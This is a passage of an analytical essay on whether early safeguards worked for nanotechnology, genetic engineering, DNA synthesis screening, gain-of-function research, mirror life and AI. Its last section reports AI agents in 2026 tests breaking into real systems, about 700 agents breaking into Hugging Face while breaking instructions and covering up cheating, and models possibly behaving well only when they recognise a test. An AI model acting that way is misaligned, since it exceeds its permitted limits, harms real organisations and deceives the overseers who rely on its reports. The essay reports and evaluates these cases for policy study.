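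Smalley was wrong about water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. Drexler wrote in a letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), that none of the scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions would endorse this part of his argument. But Smalley's last objection was better. Drexler had theory and computer models to support him, but he could not point to a working machine or to a long list of reactions that experimenters had carried out in this way. The National Research Council's committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet predict how fast or how accurate such manufacturing might become. In 2003, the experts could not have told an official whether safeguards were necessary.

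The two men also disagreed about the effects of the warning. Smalley had read 30 essays by Texas schoolchildren, nearly half of whom believed self-copying nanobots were possible. He accused Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". Smalley was a leading advocate of public spending on nanotechnology and believed that such fears threatened support for it. Drexler thought that calming people with false claims of impossibility would cause a worse backlash later.

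### Factories without replicators

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published the factory design that removed most of the reason to fear accidental grey goo. The factory gets its instructions, raw materials and energy from outside. Small fixed machines make parts and larger ones join them together, as on an assembly line. The factory could still copy itself, but only while somebody supplied it, and any part taken out of it would be inert.

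The safer design was also the more efficient one, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult extra work of building a replicator that could survive in the wild. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the runaway scenario an "obsolete distraction", although no physical law rules it out. The safer design was a cheap and effective safeguard because manufacturers would not need persuading to use it. Engineers found it by working out the designs in more detail, and the guidelines had little to do with it.

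The new design also made the guidelines less useful. Their main rule would now be easy for honest manufacturers to follow, and it would not stop anyone who built a replicator as a weapon. In the 2006 version, Jacobstein accepted that the main risk lay in what the factories might make, such as large quantities of cheap weapons. He proposed defending against a determined attacker with monitoring and an artificial immune system, which is close to the shield that Joy had thought too dangerous.

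Drexler wrote in 2004 that researchers had begun dropping small self-copying machines from their designs more than ten years earlier, but the public still feared them. He did not regret describing the risk, though he wished he had chosen a duller name than "grey goo" and had talked about desktop factories sooner. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that molecular manufacturing had become "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. People who wanted money for ordinary nanoscience had a reason to dismiss the whole idea, including the military dangers that Drexler considered serious. An early warning can therefore make a subject harder to discuss, a drawback that people who argue for early safeguards usually leave out.

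### From grey goo to toxic particles

Meanwhile, companies were selling products with nanoscale ingredients, which had their own risks. In June 2003, the British government asked its national academies of science and engineering to investigate. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. None of the industrial representatives the academies consulted had raised the subject.

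The academies worried more about loose particles that people might inhale. Particles react at their surfaces, and small particles have far more surface for their mass. A cube one centimetre across has 6 square centimetres of surface, but the same material cut into cubes 10 nanometres across has 600 square metres. A substance that is harmless in lumps may therefore be toxic as a fine powder. Carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin, might also harm the lungs as asbestos does.

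The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, that the government prohibit their release to clean up polluted groundwater, and that employers restrict exposure to airborne nanotubes until scientists knew more. They also recommended a research centre funded at £5–6 million a year for ten years. These early safeguards drew on what doctors already knew about dust and asbestos, so they required much less prediction than the Foresight guidelines. Later research supported the suspicion about nanotubes. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh found that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type as possibly carcinogenic.

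Governments were slow to fund safety research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, examined spending in 2005. It estimated that highly relevant safety research received about 1% of the American government's $1.1 billion investment in nanotechnology, or $11 million, and found no apparent strategy behind the work, Project Syndicate reports. Estimates of the funding needed ranged from $50 million to $100 million a year. In March 2007 the British government's science advisers warned that it was also investing too little in this research. By then more than 500 nanotechnology products were on sale. If governments neglected a risk that was already present and that their own academies had described, they were unlikely to do more about one that was decades away.

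### Did the early attention help?

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation at Arizona State University, write in The Conversation that nanotechnology could easily have suffered the kind of backlash that genetically modified crops did. Campaign groups disputed claims that nanotechnology was safe, protesters demonstrated, and extremists targeted researchers with bombs. American officials responded by consulting widely, including with people who knew little about the science, and a 2003 law committed the government to continue doing so. Maynard and Dudley credit these consultations, along with international standards and partnerships, with letting the field thrive.

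Maynard took part in much of the work he praises, and he was also chief science adviser to the project that found the 1% figure. Without a similar country that skipped the consultation, nobody can tell how much difference it made. A large backlash may never have been likely, because only 29% of British people in the academies' survey had heard of nanotechnology and only 19% could define it. Some of the successes would probably have come anyway, since chip makers had been using nanoscale features for 20 years. The consultation may well have improved the handling of nanomaterials, but it is hardly evidence about molecular manufacturing, which official programmes mostly did not address.

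The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the opposite case in 2007. He argued that speculative ethics depends on a slide from "if" to "then". A writer supposes that some machine is possible, describes the problems it would cause, and soon treats those problems as urgent, although nobody has shown that the machine is likely. Ethical concern is scarce, he thought, and people who direct it at imagined futures have less for what laboratories are doing now. Drexler and two co-authors had also warned against squandering concern on illusory problems in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*.

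Nordmann is right that grey goo dominated public discussion long after engineers had turned to other concerns, but it diverted little money from other research. In 2003 the National Science Foundation gave $1.3 million to a University of South Carolina programme that covered self-replication among other subjects. Even if the programme had spent all of it on self-replication, that would have been only about 0.1% of a year's federal spending on nanotechnology. Safety research was short of money because governments spent almost all their nanotechnology funding on developing the technology.

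Sandler (2009), in *Nanotechnology*, lists "too soon to tell" among the common misconceptions about the field's ethical issues. Sandler's point is a good answer to people who wanted to put off studying nanoparticles, but it is less convincing for nanofactories, because in 1999 it was too soon to tell which design anyone would build.

### Rules that nobody has been able to test

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann divided nanotechnology into four levels, from ordinary chemistry and nanomaterials up to fast, large-scale manufacturing with atomic precision. They expected substantial risks only at the fourth, which they placed decades away, and considered the other dangers they studied more urgent. This was a notable judgement from the Foresight Institute, which had campaigned on the subject for thirty years. In *Designing a Nano-Safe Future* (2018), Umbrello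 agreed that the technology did not exist, but still wanted designers and regulators to begin at once.

Progress since then has been at the lower levels. Silicon Quantum Computing, a company in Sydney, makes experimental computer chips by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon with a microscope tip. This is precise but very slow, and the tip cannot build another microscope. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assembly to be helping to end poverty and disease by the 2020s, but there is no sign of that yet. AI may speed up progress, although MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is a reason to leave most preparation until later.

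The absence of a nanotechnology disaster is no evidence that the guidelines work, because no disaster would have happened without them either. No one can know whether companies would follow voluntary rules once they could make money by breaking them. Zyvex's early support is little evidence either way, since the company had no assemblers to restrict and employed two of the people who wrote the rules.

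Engineers can test some of the design rules on other things that copy themselves. In 2015 two American teams applied the "vitamin" rule to living cells by altering bacteria so that they could not live without an artificial amino acid. One team grew about 100 billion of the bacteria and found none that had escaped this dependence. This is encouraging evidence that the rule could contain an accident, even in organisms that mutate, though it would not stop someone from deliberately building a replicator without the dependence.

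## Have early safeguards worked in biotechnology?

In 1975, before the Foresight guidelines applied the same idea to self-copying machines, biologists agreed to design bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. This was the first organised attempt to make genetic engineering safe before it had harmed anyone. Since then, scientists and governments have also tried checking orders for custom-made DNA, restricting research that makes germs more dangerous, and agreeing never to create "mirror life".

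### The 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. Two years later, other Californian researchers found a simple way to splice genes from one organism into another, so many laboratories could now do such work.

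In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but by Berg's account scientists everywhere kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people from more than a dozen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended.

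The participants agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory hygiene, while high-risk ones needed sealed rooms with air locks and filtered air. They thought a few experiments should wait. The British biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for a second barrier, bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. For some experiments it required bacteria of which no more than one in 100 million could survive in nature, so an accident releasing a billion would leave at most about ten alive. Biologists could rely on both barriers without knowing what a new gene would do.

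NIH then loosened the guidelines as evidence came in. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. By the early 1980s, most gene-splicing experiments needed no federal approval. This process resembles the planned adaptation described earlier.

Critics mainly objected to who had taken part. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for more than six months while a panel of ordinary residents studied it. The panel let the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's, so wider participation would probably not have prevented the Asilomar agreement. Some scientists thought the whole exercise excessive, and James Watson came to regret signing Berg's letter.

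The organisers also kept deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but misuse may have been the larger danger. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the same methods, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The risk was certainly small when the biologists acted, and for most of the experiments it may have been close to zero. No epidemic has come from a gene-spliced organism. This is better evidence than the lack of known disasters from nanotechnology, because scientists have done these experiments in enormous numbers, but it still cannot show that the containment was necessary. The burden was small, with some experiments delayed by about seven months and others subject to awkward rules for several years. The safeguard kept up with the risk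 of accidents, the only danger it addressed. However, nearly everyone with influence wanted the rules loosened, including the new biotechnology companies, the first of which opened in 1976, and the evidence happened to support them. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence of whether scientists would hold back if the experiments looked dangerous and the profits were large.

The guidelines have lasted nearly fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards, not only altered genes, and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. It would apply to all biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project.

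### Screening orders for DNA

The 1976 guidelines governed what biologists did in their own laboratories. By 2002, a laboratory could buy made-to-order DNA from a company. That year, a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that it had built a working poliovirus from commercially available pieces, without using any live virus. One of the scientists said the experiment was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

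*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes two ways a DNA supplier can look for misuse. In sequence screening, the company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In customer screening, it checks that the customer is a real person or institution. If an order matches something dangerous, someone finds out what the customer wants the DNA for before the company makes it. Many legitimate laboratories need such sequences, for example to develop vaccines, so the company doesn't automatically refuse an order that matches.

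Some companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. The American firm Blue Heron tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a short fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the purchase showed how little checking went on. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, partly to have sensible rules in place before anything bad happened and partly to avoid clumsy ones, such as a 2004 law against making the smallpox virus that was worded so loosely it arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine.

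Falling DNA prices have put the technology in more hands while making it harder for manufacturers to afford screening orders for dangerous sequences. In the early 2000s, a company charged several dollars for each letter of a made-to-order gene, and by the late 2010s the price was below ten cents. Suppose that a gene is 1,000 letters long and that an expert needs an hour, at $60, to investigate a suspicious match. The investigation adds about 1% to the cost of the gene at $5 a letter ($5,000 in total), but 60% at ten cents a letter ($100 in total). In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check. Other firms and outside critics thought it weaker than existing practice, and the two companies dropped it within months.

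They then helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members still follow a common protocol. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its own orders, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. This is an unusual case of an industry asking for regulation, and it does so because companies that already pay for screening want their rivals to pay too.

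#### Twenty-one years from advice to rule

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory standards for screening DNA orders, and said that scientists with federal grants should have to buy DNA only from companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because they could update it faster than a law. They issued the guidance in 2010 and did not finish revising it until 2023. One attempt to review it stalled in 2018, the same year a Canadian team reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA.

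A 2024 framework tied federal funding to screening. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the board's advice.

The new policy is stronger than anything before it, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 letters or more, compared with 200 in the 2010 guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must have verified the screening software, and it will also test suppliers with mock dangerous orders. Benchtop DNA printers must not print anything the software has not cleared. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose federal money for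 up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

But privately funded buyers can still use a supplier that does not screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports objections from several biologists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that people can alter germs without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

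Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the American rules with those elsewhere:

| Place | What the rule requires | Whom it binds | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buying only from suppliers that screen | Recipients of federal life-science money | Issued November 2026; full force October 2027 |
| European Union | Screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA there | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
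| Britain | Nothing; guidance only | Nobody | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Screening | Private suppliers | Bill stalled over other provisions on genetic modification |
| China | Nothing nationally | Nobody, though some large firms follow the industry protocol | None |

British ministers were considering going further with a screening law in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. In the United States, bills in both houses of Congress would extend the screening duty to suppliers regardless of who their customers are. The heads of several leading AI companies supported a June 2026 open letter in favour of mandatory screening. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Because foreign companies want to sell to them, a rule for the whole American market might reach about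 half of all orders. A large gap would remain, since ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers in China.

Screening probably can't cover every supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Janika and Tessa, who work for a biosecurity funder, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. Up to one in five could then still ship without checking, so Monrad and colleagues also want to prevent outsiders from identifying those suppliers. This is sensible, but the safeguard would then depend on attackers not finding them, which makes it weaker than complete coverage.

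#### Proteins redesigned by AI

Most screening programs look for resemblance to known dangers, but AI tools can now rewrite a protein so that it keeps its function while its sequence looks quite different. In October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported in *Science* on a test of four screening programs against AI-redesigned proteins. The team redesigned 72 harmful proteins, such as toxins, into more than 70,000 variants, which existed only on a computer. The programs' results differed widely, and the weakest missed most of the variants. After the developers improved their software, the programs caught on average 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

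The team told suppliers and the government about the weakness long before publishing, and gave the sensitive details to an organisation that releases them only to approved researchers. This is a good model for handling an information hazard, and one of the few cases in this history where a safeguard improved before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness. However, the 97% detection rate covers variants that a computer predicted would work, and nobody had tested how many would. The remaining 3% went undetected, and designers' tools will keep improving. In 2010 the American National Academies found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. Until somebody can, each fix will address the disguises that researchers have already thought of.

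The first companies began screening DNA orders when the danger was still small because few people had the skills to turn DNA into a working virus. Their software has roughly kept up with the danger since then, but the law has not. Officials caused most of the delay, even though they had a workable proposal in 2006 and faced no determined opposition from the industry.

### Research that makes germs more dangerous

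Screening is meant to stop outsiders. A different dispute concerns gain-of-function research, in which trained scientists in secure laboratories give a germ new abilities in order to study it.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start to spread that way, and which changes health officials should watch for. That December, the federal advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to a year. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full.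 The researchers showed restraint by pausing, but the review that prompted the pause began only after the viruses had been made.

Experts' estimates of the risk that the work would start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past infections among staff in high-security laboratories, which put the chance of an infection at about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They estimated that an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic, so the risk of a pandemic was between 0.01% and about 0.1% per laboratory per year. Fouchier took account of the particular precautions in his own laboratory and concluded that his research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

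Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to a very careful one. But his figure of 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, is believable only if every precaution works as intended and no two fail together. In 2014, American government laboratories may have exposed dozens of their staff to live anthrax. They also shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

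Those accidents led the Obama administration to stop funding gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronavirus diseases that October. In 2017 officials replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews, but funding agencies decided which projects to send for review and sent only a handful. After Covid-19 emerged, people argued bitterly about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and the question is still unsettled. A broader American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The day before, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime.

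The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but officials took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. If the risk is real but less than substantial, a single independent body must review the project first. Scientists must state in writing which category their work falls into, if either, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of those who answer "neither".

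Earlier policies relied much more on lists of named germs, which miss anything new. The present one is based on what an experiment might produce. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against this research for years, approves of the change because no list could cover everything that biologists might do. But the new approach is vaguer. Changing which animals a virus can infect is one of the seven results the policy covers, yet researchers do this routinely to test vaccines in mice. Whether they can continue depends on how reviewers judge the possible harm to society. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's strategy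 chief would rather invest in safer facilities and training.

This is the least successful of the four safeguards. The danger was no longer small when officials first acted, and they have issued five sets of rules since 2012, mostly in response to a scandal, an accident or a pandemic. The prohibition still does not cover private research or research funded by other governments. The frequent changes are also a problem, because a laboratory that expects different rules in two years has little reason to build its procedures around the current ones.

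### Mirror life

The July 2026 policy also contains a footnote about mirror organisms, which nobody can make yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things almost always use only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms.

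In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria can, but in a 299-page technical report the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still spread. They judged the ability to create one to be "at least a decade away" and dependent on large investments, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

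Several of these scientists had regarded a mirror organism as a goal, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her work towards one. Their warning is more persuasive than one from outsiders because they were arguing against their own research. Unlike grey goo, mirror bacteria looked more dangerous on closer study.

Mirror life fits the four premises of the argument for early action better than any other case in this literature. The present risk is zero, and it would jump when somebody made the first viable organism. Controls would burden few people now, because no company sells mirror bacteria and few laboratories are close to making them. After that first organism, it might be too late for any safeguard to work. In the worked example on timing, q, the chance that a late safeguard will be possible, would be close to zero here, so waiting has almost no value. Researchers at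 RAND, an American policy institute, reach the same conclusion. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they reject even adaptive rules of the kind that worked after Asilomar, because there may be few warning signs before the first organism exists.

As usual, the weak premise in the case for early safeguards is that people know enough about the risk. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, and the same molecular mismatch that hides it from an immune system might make it bad at infecting anything. Building one to find out would create the danger that safeguards are meant to prevent. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the subject from October 2026, suggests a way around Collingridge's dilemma by studying how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image nutrients. The mismatch is the same in both directions, so the results give some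 indication of how a mirror bacterium would fare in the wild. The experiment creates no new organism, and few technologies offer such a safe way to study a harm in advance.

In February 2025, after the warning, scientists discussed mirror life at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, held on the same site, and many of them signed a statement against creating it. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester that year and in Singapore in September 2026. The American policy has more force than any of these statements because it classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so bars federal funding for it. This is a very rare case of a government restricting a technology about a decade before anyone expects it to work. Like the other American rules, the policy does not cover privately funded research.

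The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that some researchers doubted the wisdom of alarms and moratoriums so far ahead of any proof that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. Others worry about losing the benefits of the research. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) says the discussion has so far focused too much on the dangers. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that one speaker at a meeting of the Biophysical Society of Japan argued that creating mirror life would greatly speed up the development of new drugs and materials.

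Most of these benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) apply to mirror biology a method they developed for judging gain-of-function experiments. They conclude that the molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of the organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. Allowing the molecules but not the organisms seems right, although this limit will be hard to maintain. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. A ban on only the finished organism may let legitimate medical research bring laboratories to the point where they could easily make one, while a ban on earlier steps may deprive patients of useful drugs because of a danger that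 is still hypothetical.

RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that there is still time, and that every actor able to create mirror life must choose not to. A single laboratory could break such an agreement, as Joliot's did in 1939. RAND's researchers therefore want the United States to begin with the other scientific powers, above all China, and to share its risk assessments with them openly.

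## Is there still time to build safeguards for AI?

Scientists can still agree never to create mirror life, because nobody has made any. Companies already sell general AI systems, so safeguards for AI have to deal with a technology that exists and is improving quickly. The first premise of the argument for acting early is that the risk is still small. This was easy to accept in 2014, when Beckstead and Ord wrote that general AI existed only in primitive forms, but it now needs evidence.

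Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher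 risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, that severe unknown faults are unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from many of the remaining faults. These claims resemble the layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, and these layers can also fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would undermine several of the claims at once.

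The first premise therefore probably still held in the summer of 2026, but mainly because of a limit on capability that AI companies are working hard to remove.

### How fast the abilities are growing

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the three steps in the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do each task. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and read off the length at which that chance is 50%. The curve has roughly this form:

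chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours and 80% of those that take a person about 7 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may finish much faster than a person would.

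In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At this rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, so in another year the longest would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

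Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can check many of the answers. Models do worse when success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

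Companies' own figures are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about two or three hours for everyday research at OpenAI, far below 27 hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts like METR's badly exaggerate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right about what AI can do now. But between March and October, the success rate in OpenAI's estimates rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress on ordinary work is slower than on the benchmark, but still fast compared with the pace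 of legislation.

AI is also speeding up AI research. METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this number. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

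Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and Szilard faced the same conflict between openness and danger in 1939. But if the estimate is right, governments have less time than they would expect from past progress. The blinding laser protocol took six years. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as far in that time as it once would have in twelve years.

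### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents broke into real computer systems several times in 2026, during exercises their testers meant to be harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, the testers told a model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search had missed some records, and Anthropic found the fourth case seven months after it happened, while collecting files for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real, but it saw no attempt to conceal what they had done.

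In a separate test, the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access. The model exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. METR's investigators found that about 700 agents took part.

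People draw different lessons from the Hugging Face case. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI to seize power. The main differences, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, are that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own will, and expects new risks to resemble old ones more than the alarm suggests. It accepts, however, that the agents broke their instructions and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. The two sides agree on most of what the agents did, and both views support the same first precautions of isolating the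 tests properly and watching the agents more closely.

These were warnings that people survived and could learn from, which Bostrom thought an existential risk would not provide. Some organisations did learn. The AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. OpenAI's researchers spent 77% more working weeks on safety in September than in January, and the increase sped up after the Hugging Face break-in. But an organisation can learn from a warning only once somebody notices it, and Anthropic took seven months to notice one.

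### Promises that depend on capability

The leading developers rely mainly on a form of planned adaptation in which their promises take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company must strengthen its protections before releasing it.

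At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks that set limits on the risks of their models. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The commitments are voluntary, each company chooses its own limits, and no authority can punish a company that breaks its commitments.

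Anthropic, which published the first such framework in 2023, promised to pause if its models became too capable for its protections. Early in 2026 it replaced this policy with a looser one, under which it undertakes to publish a risk report every three to six months and to seek outside reviews. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The case for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Mowshowitz replies that the industry-wide measures are what Anthropic itself says safety requires, so by its own standard anything less is not enough. In an exchange Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive,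 Dario Amodei, answers another critic by listing costly choices the company has made anyway, including delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

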